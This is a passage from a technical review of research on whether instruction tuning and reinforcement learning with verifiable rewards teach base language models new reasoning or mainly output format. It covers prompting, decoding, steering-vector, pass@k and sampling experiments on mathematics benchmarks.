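The simplest substitute for tuning is a prompt with examples. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) introduced URIAL, a fixed prompt containing general instructions and as few as three examples that show the style of a helpful answer. With this prompt, the base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B outscored their tuned versions. The scores again measured chat quality, so they extend the LIMA result but don't test multi-step work.

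Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, instruction-tuned 90 models themselves, so they knew which tasks the training data covered. Their main tuned model was Llama-2 13B, trained on 20,000 examples from 37 tasks that did not include GSM8K. The base model's accuracy on GSM8K was 0.7% with no examples in the prompt and 58.2% with solved examples from the benchmark's training set. The tuned model scored 51.0% with no examples.

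Another test used a version of the model tuned to write two examples of its own before answering. Given those examples, the base model scored 52.0% on GSM8K. This suggests that tuning had taught the model to work out from the question alone what it would otherwise have learned from solved examples.

The GSM8K scores may not be comparable with those from other studies. The results table lists a score of 25% for random guessing, which makes no sense for problems whose answer can be any number. If the test instead offered four options, it was easier than the usual version. The base model's 0.7% would then be far below chance, which suggests that the grader could not read the model's answers.

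The tuned model clearly outperformed the base model on tasks in its training data. On one of these, SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the tuned model scored 80.7%, while the base model with solved examples scored 37.0%, barely above the 33% expected from guessing. Both models stayed at chance on a puzzle about following seven objects through a series of swaps, which was not in the training data. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning extends what a base model can do on the tasks it covers but does not create fundamentally new abilities. They used a single pass through the data and no reinforcement learning, which is light training by current standards, so the conclusion may not hold for models with far more training.

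Results for Mistral-7B show that format can reverse such a comparison. On GSM8K, the base model scored 29.7% without examples in the prompt, and the tuned model scored 1.9%. Bigoulaeva and colleagues report that the tuned model's answers were hard to grade because it often added unnecessary text and sometimes printed every option with a tick beside its choice. Tuning on 20,000 examples probably did not destroy the model's arithmetic.

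Solved examples can also teach more than format. GSM8K's training answers include the working, so an example can show a model how to split up a problem as well as where to put the answer. A tester can separate these effects by keeping the examples' layout but making their arithmetic wrong. If accuracy holds up, most of the examples' benefit came from their layout.

### Chain-of-thought decoding

Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, found a substitute that adds no examples at all. It changes only how the program picks tokens from the base model's probabilities. Munjal and colleagues later used a version of it for the base models in their comparison of eight pairs. The full procedure is:

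1. Write the question after "Q:" and end the prompt with "A:".
2. Find the ten tokens that the model considers most likely to come next.
3. Start one answer from each of these tokens, and continue each answer greedily.
4. Find the final answer in each of the ten outputs, for example by taking the last number.
5. Measure how confident the model was when it wrote that answer, and keep the answer with the highest confidence.

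The confidence measure is the average gap in probability between the model's two most likely choices for each token of the final answer. Suppose the answer is "64". If the model gave "6" a probability of 0.95 and the second most likely token 0.03, and gave "4" a probability of 0.90 and the second most likely token 0.06, the gaps are 0.92 and 0.84, and the confidence is 0.88.

One of Wang and Zhou's examples is to find the cost of 16 glasses at $5 each when every second glass costs 60% of that price, which is $64 in total. PaLM-2 Large, a base model from Google, immediately answered $60 under greedy decoding, with a confidence of 0.029. When its answer began with the tenth most likely first token instead, the model calculated the full price, subtracted the discount, and reached $64 with a confidence of 0.994.

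On GSM8K as a whole, the method raised PaLM-2 Large's score from 34.8% to 63.2%. The tuned version, whose training data included many worked solutions, scored 67.8%. For Mistral-7B, the method raised the base model's score from 9.9% to 25.1%.

The prompt contained no examples and the model's parameters did not change, so the ability to solve these extra problems must have come from pretraining. The base model lacked the habit of working in steps, which people often group with answer format.

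The method's use of ten attempts cannot explain most of the gain, because sampling ten answers in the ordinary way and taking the most common one raised PaLM-2 Large only to 40.6%. Most of those samples began with a direct answer, so they repeated the same kind of guess. Choosing well among the ten outputs also mattered. On the first 100 GSM8K problems, picking the output with the highest overall probability gave 37% accuracy, lower than the 44% from greedy decoding, while picking by confidence in the final answer gave 72%.

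Chain-of-thought decoding also improved the tuned PaLM-2 Large, so using it on the base model but greedy decoding on the tuned one understates the gap between them. The method also depends on at least one of the base model's likely openings leading to suitable reasoning. Wang and Zhou found fewer such openings on complex, artificial tasks, where the model had to learn a procedure from solved examples.

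### Three hand-written rules

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, tried to get a base model to behave like an assistant with rules simple enough to write by hand. At each step, their program multiplies the base model's probability for every possible token by a weight from the rules, then rescales the results to add up to one:

*p*(token) = *p*_base(token) × *p*_rules(token) / *Z*,

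where *Z* is the sum of the products over all tokens. The rules do three things:

- They make the token that ends the response more likely as the response gets longer.
- They change the probabilities of 15 tokens by fixed amounts. For example, they make "I" and "We" less likely, because the base model often used these words to begin a mistaken refusal.
- They penalise any token that the response already contains.

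A language model judged the answers against those of Llama-2-7B tuned on the LIMA examples. The base Llama-2-7B won 2.4% of the comparisons, and the same model with the rules won 24.4%. Equal quality would have given 50%. Removing any one rule lowered the win rate to between 10% and 16%.

The rules contain no facts and no problem-solving method, so the improvement came from what the base model already knew. But the experiment measured chat quality. On arithmetic, the rules would probably be a poor substitute for tuning, because working through a problem means repeating numbers from earlier steps, which the last rule penalises.

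Hewitt and colleagues also trained models on the LIMA responses with the instructions removed. The training data didn't show which response belonged to which instruction, yet these models won 43.3% of comparisons with the fully tuned version of Llama-2-7B. The base model seems to have been able to match responses to instructions already. It assigned a higher probability to the correct response to an instruction than to a randomly chosen one 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the tuned model.

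A related argument for the superficial alignment hypothesis is that tuning leaves most token choices unchanged. Lin and colleagues found that a base model would have chosen 77.7% of the tokens in a good assistant's response anyway. Hewitt and colleagues point out that this proves little, because a weak chess program might choose the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, yet knowing which moves to change, and how, could require all of the strong program's skill. In a multi-step problem, the one token that differs may be the operation that determines the answer. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of what chat tuning changes is stylistic, but concludes from its own token analysis that reasoning ability may be less superficial.

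### One opening word

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) apply the same kind of test to RLVR in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*. They left all the model's own parameters unchanged and used RLVR on mathematics problems to train steering vectors, which are lists of numbers added to the model's internal state as it processes text. Venhoff and colleagues had previously linked behaviours such as backtracking to directions in that internal state.

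On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training one vector per layer worked almost as well as training the whole model. It raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 14.3% to 42.9%, compared with 43.8% after full training. A single vector at the last layer raised the average to 29.4%. Because no layers follow it, this vector cannot change any calculation inside the model and can only make some output tokens more likely than others.

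The last-layer vector most favoured the token "To", mainly as the first word of the response, as in "To find the total, we...". Sinii and colleagues then removed the vector and added "To" to the end of each prompt instead. The untrained model's accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the vector. The added word started the model on a worked solution, much as a different first token did in Wang and Zhou's experiment.

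Some of the total gain came from elsewhere. The 14.3% starting point is for random sampling at a temperature of 1, and the untrained model scored 24.8% under greedy decoding. Adding "To" also raised the greedy score by 10 to 11 points, to about 35% before any training. The prompt may also have lowered the model's scores. Under greedy decoding, it solved 52.2% of MATH-500 problems, whereas Liu and colleagues reported 69.0% for the same model when the prompt contained only the question.

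The effect was weaker on Llama 3.1 8B, where the last-layer vector favoured "Step". Sinii and colleagues used the instruct version of that model, which had probably already learned to write out its working.

Applying the formula to the published scores gives these shares:

| Substitute | Model | What the score measures | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| URIAL prompt | Mistral-7B, Llama-2-70B | Chat quality | Over 100% |
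| Solved examples | Llama-2 13B | Accuracy on GSM8K | 114% |
| Chain-of-thought decoding | PaLM-2 Large | Accuracy on GSM8K | 86% |
| Three rules | Llama-2-7B | Chat quality | 46% |
| Last-layer vector | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks | 51% |

The vector is the only substitute in the table that needed training on mathematics problems. Its share is of the gain from RLVR rather than from alignment tuning.

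### Training on wrong reasoning

A tester who can train models can check more directly by keeping the form of the training data and corrupting the reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) did this to test whether the worked solutions used in supervised training have to be correct if reinforcement learning follows. They used OLMo-2-1B, a 1-billion-parameter base model that solved 22.0% of GSM8K problems in a single attempt.

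They began by collecting 601 wrong solutions from a trial run and sorting the mistakes into six types:

- miscalculating a result
- using a number that appears nowhere in the problem
- using the wrong operation
- putting a number from the problem in the wrong place
- adding an unnecessary step
- leaving out a step

A program then inserted one of these mistakes into correct GSM8K solutions and carried it through the remaining steps. In one problem, 6 students have brown eyes and black hair, half of the brown-eyed students have black hair, and two thirds of the class have brown eyes. The correct solution finds 12 brown-eyed students and a class of 18. Changing the 6 to an 8 produces a solution that looks as orderly but finds 16 brown-eyed students and a class of 24.

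Misra and colleagues made 360 corrupted training sets by varying the type of mistake (six types), its position (first or last equation), the share of solutions affected (10% to 100% in steps of 10), and whether the working, the final answer or both were wrong. They trained a model on each of these sets and another on a correct set, then gave all 361 models the same reinforcement learning on GSM8K problems with correct answers. Accuracy figures below are pass@2 unless stated otherwise.

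Before reinforcement learning, accuracy was 43.6% for models trained on the correct set and averaged 13.8% for those trained on sets in which every solution was corrupted. After reinforcement learning, the models reached about 60% regardless of what share of their training solutions had been wrong. The worst training set lowered accuracy by 43.6 points before reinforcement learning, which was nearly all of it, and by only 1.8 points afterwards.

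The initial fall overstated the loss of reasoning because the grader checked only the final answer. The most damaging combination was correct working followed by a wrong final answer. A model that had learned this pattern could solve a problem correctly and still get no credit.

In another experiment, Misra and colleagues removed nearly all the reasoning from the training data. Each example was three lines long, with a question such as "What is 655 + 115?", one line of working and an answer. In the wrong version, the working gave the sum as 26.

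| Supervised training before reinforcement learning | Accuracy after it |
|---|---|
| None | 35.0% |
| Correct GSM8K solutions | 60.7% |
| Eight correct three-line examples | 60.9% |
| Eight wrong three-line examples | 69.3% |

Eight incorrect sums cannot have taught the model to solve word problems, so their benefit must have come from the layout. The grader accepted an answer only if it followed a particular marker, and the model trained by reinforcement learning alone formatted its solutions badly. A correct solution without the marker would earn no reward, leaving reinforcement learning with few successes to build on. A few examples of the layout would fix this. The advantage over reinforcement learning alone also shrank when the models had more attempts. At pass@32, reinforcement learning alone reached 80.1%, and every other starting point added less than 10 points.

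The ranking within the table is less certain. Eight wrong sums have no obvious advantage over eight correct ones, so the 8-point gap between them may be chance variation between training runs. If it is, the similar gap between the wrong sums and the GSM8K solutions could be chance too. But nearly all the three-line training sets, which ranged from 8 to 256 examples, led to better results than any of the 361 GSM8K sets, which is evidence that this second gap is real. Misra and colleagues suspect that long training on full solutions leaves a model with less variety for reinforcement learning to explore. Training a model on eight full GSM8K solutions would help show whether the content or the amount of training was responsible.

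They also report almost no correlation between a model's accuracy before and after reinforcement learning. That adds little, because the models all finished near 60%, which left little variation for earlier accuracy to explain. The study used one small model and one set of grade-school problems, so it is unclear whether wrong examples would be as harmless on harder problems.

### Adding more correct examples

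*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) tests the same idea with the opposite approach, adding correct examples and checking when the improvement stops. Raghavendra and colleagues trained Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral base models, without reinforcement learning, on up to 10,000 examples each for mathematics, multi-hop questions, coding and following instructions.

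Accuracy rose as a power law, *P* ∝ *D*^(1/*b*), where *D* is the number of examples and *b* is a constant fitted to each model and task. If *b* were 4, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.8. The curve must flatten before accuracy reaches 100%, but it had not levelled off after a few hundred examples, whereas the superficial alignment hypothesis would suggest that it should have.

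Labeling the mistakes in the models' wrong answers with GPT-4o helped show what was improving. Formatting mistakes reached a minimum after about 100 examples, on both GSM8K and the multi-hop questions, while reasoning and arithmetic mistakes kept falling as the number of examples grew. GPT-4o's labels may contain errors, but the pattern fits the rise in accuracy, which better formatting could no longer explain.

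They also trained one copy of Llama-3 8B on the LIMA examples and others on 1,000 examples of a single task. The "preferred" columns show how often GPT-4o, acting as judge, chose each model's answers.

| Task | LIMA model: accuracy | Task model: accuracy | LIMA model: preferred | Task model: preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Multi-hop questions | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

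On mathematics, the judge nearly always preferred the model that made far more errors. An experiment that measures only chat quality could therefore confirm the superficial alignment hypothesis while missing a large difference in multi-step accuracy. The table gives another reason to doubt the GSM8K scores from Bigoulaeva and colleagues. It would be surprising if the older Llama-2 13B scored 58.2% with a few solved examples when Llama-3 8B reached only 46.5% after training on 1,000 examples.

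### Whether the two studies conflict

The two studies' results do not contradict each other, because Raghavendra and colleagues stopped after supervised training, while Misra and colleagues also measured what happens after reinforcement learning. Before reinforcement learning, Misra and colleagues' models scored 30 points higher when trained on correct solutions than on entirely corrupted ones, so the content of supervised training mattered in both studies.

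In Raghavendra and colleagues' experiment, supervised training on correct solutions continued to reduce reasoning mistakes long after the format had stopped improving. Misra and colleagues' proposal that supervised training teaches format and reinforcement learning teaches reasoning is therefore too simple. The results of both papers fit a narrower claim, that on easy problems reinforcement learning can make up for poor reasoning in the earlier training data, provided the model has learned the required format.

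Correct solutions may matter more on hard problems. OLMo-2-1B already solved about a fifth of GSM8K problems with one attempt at each, so reinforcement learning had successes to reward. If a base model almost never solves a problem, training on worked solutions may be the only practical way to get its first successes. Raghavendra and colleagues did not measure pass@k, so we also can't tell from their results whether more examples taught the models new solutions or made them more likely to produce solutions they could already find.

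### Why the value of format depends on the base model

A substitute can recover a lot from one base model and almost nothing from another. *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) asked models to label news claims as real, fake or ambiguous, using evidence available three days before the event, on the day, or three days after. The models had to put the label inside double square brackets and could usually write at most 128 tokens. Each score below is the average of accuracy and a related measure that gives each label equal weight.

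| Model | Base version | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.1% | 63.6% |

The Llama base model did much worse than random guessing. Xu and colleagues attribute this mainly to its failure to follow the output format, since it often continued the text instead of giving a label. Its 45-point gap is therefore weak evidence that tuning improved its reasoning. The Qwen base model mostly gave readable answers, so learning the format could raise its score only a little. Xu and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining data contained more structured reasoning. Instructions and worked solutions in mid-training, like those in Olmo 3's data, would have a similar effect.

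A high score from a base model can also mislead. When the evidence came from three days before the event and the correct label depended on that evidence alone, Qwen's base version was 83.1% accurate and its tuned version 60.3%. But 84% of the claims in that condition were ambiguous, so a model that always answered "ambiguous" would have beaten both.

Tuned models can also fail because of format. Kimi-K2-Thinking, which reasons at length before answering, scored about 1.8% with a 128-token limit and 54.6% when Xu and colleagues raised the limit to 1,024 tokens. A tuned version of Qwen3-30B scored 1.3%, probably because the prompt did not match the model's template, while a later tuned version scored 69.5%. Before attributing a gap to reasoning, a tester should count how many of each model's outputs contain no readable answer.

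## How to test whether tuning added solutions or made them more frequent

A tester can find out whether tuning taught a model new solutions or made existing ones more frequent by drawing many answers to each problem from both the base and tuned models. If the base model catches up as the number of attempts grows, tuning largely made existing solutions more frequent. Nearly all the published evidence of this kind concerns RLVR, not alignment tuning.

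### Estimating pass@k

The tester draws *n* answers to a problem and counts the *c* correct ones. The standard estimate of pass@k for that problem is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the probability that *k* answers picked at random from the *n* are all wrong. Averaging the estimates over all problems gives the benchmark score.

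Suppose a base model gets 2 of 20 samples right on every problem. Its pass@1 is 1 − 18/20 = 0.10, and its pass@10 is 1 − 43,758/184,756 = 0.76. A tuned model that is always right on 60% of the problems and never right on the rest scores 0.60 at every *k*. The two models' pass@*k* curves cross between *k* = 7, where the base model scores 0.59, and *k* = 8, where it scores 0.65. Tuning has made the model more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can no longer solve 40% of the problems.

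The number of samples per problem, *n*, should be well above the largest *k*. When *k* equals *n*, one lucky success gives a problem a score of 1.

Averages can also hide that tuning made the model solve some new problems and stop solving others, so the tester should list which problems each model solved. Chance affects these lists. A model that solves a problem in 0.3% of attempts has a 54% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, so two batches of 256 from the same model would disagree on about half of such problems. A careless tester could mistake these differences for gains and losses from tuning. Comparing two batches from the base model shows how much disagreement to expect from chance.

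### Why training on a reward reweights answers

Reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the original model has a best possible result that we can write down exactly. Let *p*_ref(*y*|*x*) be the original model's probability of answer *y* to problem *x*, *r* the reward for that answer, and β the strength of the penalty. Training looks for the model *p* that maximises the average of

*r* − β log [*p*(*y*|*x*) / *p*_ref(*y*|*x*)]

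over its own answers. Since *r* equals β log exp(*r*/β), both terms fit into one logarithm:

−β log [*p*(*y*|*x*) / (*p*_ref(*y*|*x*) exp(*r*/β))].

Dividing the lower part of the fraction by its sum over all answers, *Z*, turns it into a probability distribution and changes the total only by a constant. The average of the logarithm is then a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. The optimum is therefore

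*p*(*y*|*x*) = *p*_ref(*y*|*x*) exp(*r*/β) / *Z*.

With β = 0.25 and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, training multiplies the weight of every correct answer by e⁴, or about 55, before rescaling.

| Chance of success before | Chance after | Pass@256 before | Pass@256 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 36% | 92% | 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 75% |
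| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third row shows that reweighting alone can take a problem from almost never solved in 256 attempts to usually solved. A rise in pass@*k* therefore does not prove that the model learned a new solution, even when *k* is as large as 256.

The formula also raises the chance of success on every problem where that chance was above zero and below one. If real training followed the formula, the trained model's curve would never fall below the base model's. When the curves cross, training must have departed from the formula, which could have happened in several ways.

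First, the model learns only from answers it samples during training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this limit in group relative policy optimization, which compares each answer's reward with its group's average. A group of *G* answers is informative only if it contains both successes and failures, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*G* − *p*^*G* when each answer succeeds with probability *p*. For groups of eight, that is 57% at a success rate of 10% but only 0.08% at a rate of 0.01%. At the optimum, the 0.01% success rate would be more than fifty times higher, but a training run of ordinary length may never produce a success to learn from.

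Second, the formula treats each problem separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for all of them, so an update that favours one method on one problem can make a different method rarer on another.

Third, many developers drop the penalty. Without it, a model that always gives the same correct solution earns as much reward as one that alternates among ten correct ones, so the objective does not reward keeping the other nine.

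A language model gives every possible text some probability, so its chance of success is never exactly zero. In practice, "zero" means that successes are too rare to find. Cai and colleagues calculate that 256 failures in a row show, with 95% confidence, only that the chance of success is below about 1.2%.

### Base models that overtake trained ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the best-known case that RLVR adds no solutions. For mathematics, they compared Llama 3.1 8B and several Qwen2.5 base models with versions of each that had gone straight from pretraining to RLVR. The RLVR models led with one attempt (*k* = 1), but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then passed them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model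 led by about 9 points at *k* = 128.

The base and RLVR models received the same prompt, without solved examples, so some of RLVR's lead at small *k* may be due to format. Because the lack of examples put the base models at a disadvantage, their lead at large *k* is more convincing.

Lucky guesses are a more serious concern. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read each model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved, those with accuracy below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 of these problems, and the RLVR model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, after they left out one ambiguous case for the base model. The curves were similar for programming, where a solution is very unlikely to pass a full set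 of tests by luck. The programming and image-based comparisons started from instruction-tuned models, so they also measure the effect of RLVR alone.

The base model solved nearly all the AIME 2024 problems that the RLVR model solved. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

Yue and colleagues tested two possible causes of the narrowing. Raising the RLVR model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's helped a little but did not close the gap. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the original model left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. This is surprising, because the penalty is meant to keep the model close to its starting point, and it is evidence against the lack of a penalty being the main cause.

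They conclude that the base model limits what RLVR can reach. The results support the narrower claim that these training runs did not widen the set of problems solved within a few hundred attempts. Many of the mathematics models had trained only on GSM8K and MATH problems, with much less reinforcement learning than developers use in 2026.

### Training that raises the curve

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, report that RLVR can widen the range of problems a model can solve, and attribute the narrowing to the supervised training that usually comes before RLVR. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, saved checkpoints, and trained each one further in several ways. RLVR on GSM8K-style problems raised GSM8K pass@1 from about 2% to about 18% at a checkpoint saved after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining. RLVR applied directly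 to a checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When supervised training on worked solutions came first, it raised pass@32 substantially, and the RLVR that followed raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32.

Their explanation is that supervised training already included solutions to the same questions, leaving fewer new solutions for RLVR to add. This does not explain the mathematics results of Yue and colleagues, whose RLVR models had no supervised stage either. The Qwen base models may have been trained on similar solutions during mid-training, which would have had the same effect, but neither study tests this.

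A simpler explanation for the studies' disagreement is that 32 attempts are too few to show a crossing. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied RLVR directly to the base model Qwen3-4B and sampled 512 answers from each version on 120 AIME problems.

| Attempts (*k*) | Base model | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% |
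| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% |

Zhang and colleagues found that RLVR raised the whole curve by at least 8 points up to 64 attempts, but its lead had disappeared by 256. They would have missed this if they had stopped at 64.

Other details weaken the result from Bansal and colleagues. Some training runs from the earliest checkpoints produced no improvement, and the reported scores for those checkpoints come from the runs that worked. The researchers gave the base checkpoints eight solved examples in the prompt and the trained models none, although they chose eight because it gave the base models their best scores. On the harder MATH problems, direct RLVR did worse relative to supervised training until the researchers added 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical and reasoning text to pretraining. Increasing the model to 4 billion parameters raised its scores but not the gain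 from RLVR.

Cai and colleagues did test 256 attempts. Their method, curriculum reinforcement learning, repeats three steps:

1. Sample up to 256 answers to each training problem, and sort the problems by how many attempts the model needs.
2. Train the model on a few worked solutions from a stronger model, for problems that it barely solves or does not solve at all.
3. Run RLVR on problems from a suitable range of difficulty.

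After three rounds of curriculum training on five models, average pass@256 across AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500 was 9.8 points higher than before training. Ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Across the five models, 538 problems were unsolved in 256 attempts before training. Curriculum training made 226 of these solvable, but 350 problems were unsolved afterward, so 38 that the starting models had solved must have become unsolved.

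We cannot credit the gain to reinforcement learning alone, because each round also included 20 to 43 solutions from the stronger model. Cai and colleagues included these to give RLVR its first successes on problems where it otherwise had none. They do not report results for a model trained only on the supplied solutions, so we cannot tell how much RLVR added.

Format may also have contributed. Before curriculum training, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a model already trained to reason at length, solved only 15.2% of MATH-500 problems in one attempt, whereas the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 49.8%. This suggests that the grader missed many of the DeepSeek model's answers or that a length limit cut them off. The supplied solutions all put the final answer in a box, which could have reduced the number of answers the grader missed. The paper also reports conflicting pass@1 scores for some of the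 curriculum models, such as 63.9% and 46.1% for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, but its pass@256 scores are consistent.

### Reweighting without training

If RLVR mainly reweights a base model's answers, a better way of sampling from the base model might achieve the same gain without training. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling* using power sampling, which raises the probability of each complete solution to a power α and rescales the results to add up to one. This makes likely solutions much more likely. The method uses no answer key, so it helps only if the base model's likely solutions also tend to be correct.

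*Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) explains that power sampling sharpens the probabilities of whole solutions, while a low temperature sharpens one token at a time. Suppose a solution can begin with either of two words. The first has a probability of 0.6 and leads to ten equally likely solutions, each with an overall probability of 0.06. The second has a probability of 0.4 and leads to a single solution. With α = 4, power sampling weights the first word by 10 × 0.06⁴ and the second by 0.4⁴, so it chooses the second 99.5% of the time. A temperature of 1/4 weights them by 0.6⁴ and 0.4⁴, so it chooses the first 84% of the time.

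No program can list every possible solution, so Karan and Du approximate the distribution by repeatedly rewriting part of a solution and using the probabilities to decide whether to keep each change. They report single-attempt accuracy similar to that of a leading reinforcement learning method. The rewriting is slow, but *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version that runs 7 to 40 times faster with comparable accuracy.

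Zhang and colleagues got much less from power sampling. On MATH-500, it raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 71.1% to 73.5%, while RLVR reached 84.4%. Across three pairs of models, power sampling recovered between 18% and 27% of RLVR's gain. On AIME, it did no better overall than always taking the most likely token. Long solutions were part of the problem, since the share of AIME responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4% under the same length limit.

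These failures could occur even if RLVR taught no new solutions. RLVR uses the answer key during training, so it can favour a correct solution to which the base model assigns low probability, whereas power sampling makes that solution even less likely.

### Borrowing a few decisions from the trained model

Zhang and colleagues also had the base model write solutions with occasional help from its RLVR-trained version. At every step, both models read the text so far. If their most likely next tokens differed, the program used the RLVR model's choice. Otherwise, it sampled from the base model. About 4% of the text came from the RLVR model. On the 120 AIME problems, this raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 18.4%. The RLVR model alone scored 19.3%, so the borrowed tokens recovered 90.5% of the gain.

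Part of the benefit came from the first word. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the RLVR model's usual opening, raised accuracy to 13.2% without other help. When the program used the base model's most likely token at the later points of disagreement, accuracy reached 14.7%. The remaining 3.7 points depended on which tokens the RLVR model chose.

Simple rules could not replace those choices. RLVR models often write "Wait" before checking their work, but forcing the base model to write "Wait" at a fixed kind of position lowered accuracy to 4.5%. In the successful solutions that Zhang and colleagues examined, most of the borrowed tokens were ordinary words rather than signs of checking.

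Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, restrict the help further. They pass the base model a type of reasoning step instead of a token. The procedure is:

1. Collect solutions from the trained model and average its internal state over each sentence.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each of these states using a few patterns from a short list. The final lists have 5 to 15 patterns, which correspond to types of step such as checking a result.
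3. Run the base model over the same solutions and find the points where its next token differs from the trained model's.
4. For each type of step, train a steering vector that makes the base model more likely to produce the trained model's token at those points. A second small network learns how strongly to apply the vector.
5. To solve new problems, run both models together. When they disagree, a classifier uses the trained model's internal state to pick the type of step, and the program adds the matching vector to the base model's state.

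If this recovers most of the gain, Venhoff and colleagues argue, the base model could already carry out the steps and training taught it when to use them. The three largest pairs all start from Qwen2.5-32B, and these are their scores on MATH-500:

| Trained model | Training | Base | Base with steering | Trained | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | RLVR | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
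| R1-Distill-32B | Supervised, on another model's solutions | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | Supervised, then RLVR | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Across three mathematics benchmarks, steering recovered about 76% of the gain for the four pairs trained by RLVR. The published figure for models trained with distillation (supervised training on another model's solutions) is 11%. The individual scores average 11% only if QwQ-32B is included, and the four models trained by distillation alone average about 8%.

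### How much the classifier supplies

The phrase "knows how to reason" overstates the base model's ability if much of the improvement comes from the classifier. The classifier depends on the trained model, which processes the whole solution as it develops and determines when to intervene and which type of step to use. Venhoff and colleagues measured the classifier's contribution by removing parts of the procedure for two RLVR pairs, with 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. The full procedure recovered about 77% of the gain on GSM8K and MATH-500.

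Choosing the type of step at random lowered recovery to between 20% and 28%. Steering at random positions lowered it to −8% for the small pair and 28% for the large one. The trained model's decisions therefore account for at least half of the accuracy gain in every case. Replacing the vectors with random ones made the base model perform worse than it did without steering, so the vectors matter too.

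This dependence fits the claim that RLVR teaches a model when to use each step, but knowing when can require reasoning. To start checking at the right moment, a model needs some sign that an earlier line may be wrong. The trained model's internal state may contain that sign, which the experiment counts as timing. A clearer test would use a classifier that read only the base model's state. If it recovered nearly as much, the base model would already have the information and would only need to learn to use it.

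Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low recovery after distillation could mean either that distillation installs new types of step or that their method is bad at finding suitable vectors for these models. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, computed a vector from the internal states of the base model Llama 3.1 8B, just before points where a distilled version of it had switched approaches. Adding the vector to the distilled model made it switch more often, but adding it to the base model did not. Distillation had apparently taught the model a new response to a signal that was already there. The experiment covers one pair of models, and the signal was often present when the distilled model did not switch.

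### Predicting the outcome before training

The studies seem to conflict partly because they start from models with different abilities. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, proposes measuring two things before reinforcement learning begins. The first is how often the model produces a complete correct solution, which pass@k at a large *k* estimates. The second is whether it can carry out each necessary step when the prompt supplies the intermediate result and names the operation. Qu scores a problem by its least reliable step. The two measurements define three regimes:

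- **Amplification:** the model can do the steps and sometimes solves the whole problem. RLVR should make success more frequent, mostly raising pass@k at small *k*.
- **Composition-limited:** the model can do the steps but almost never combines them. RLVR may teach it to combine them if it samples some successes, and otherwise the model needs examples of complete solutions or rewards for partial progress.
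- **Acquisition-limited:** the model cannot reliably do one or more of the steps. It needs mid-training or supervised training on them first.

Qu tested the idea on five-digit strings with two operations. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any ten. Applying the second and then the first to 48213 gives 78213 and then 82137. Each problem combined two to four operations. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B on 150 new problems:

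| Supervised training before RLVR | Pass@1 before → after RLVR | Pass@64 before → after RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Both operations, separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both, plus 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| Both, plus 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |
| First operation only, plus 300 combined examples | 0.3% → 17.2% | 3.3% → 37.6% |

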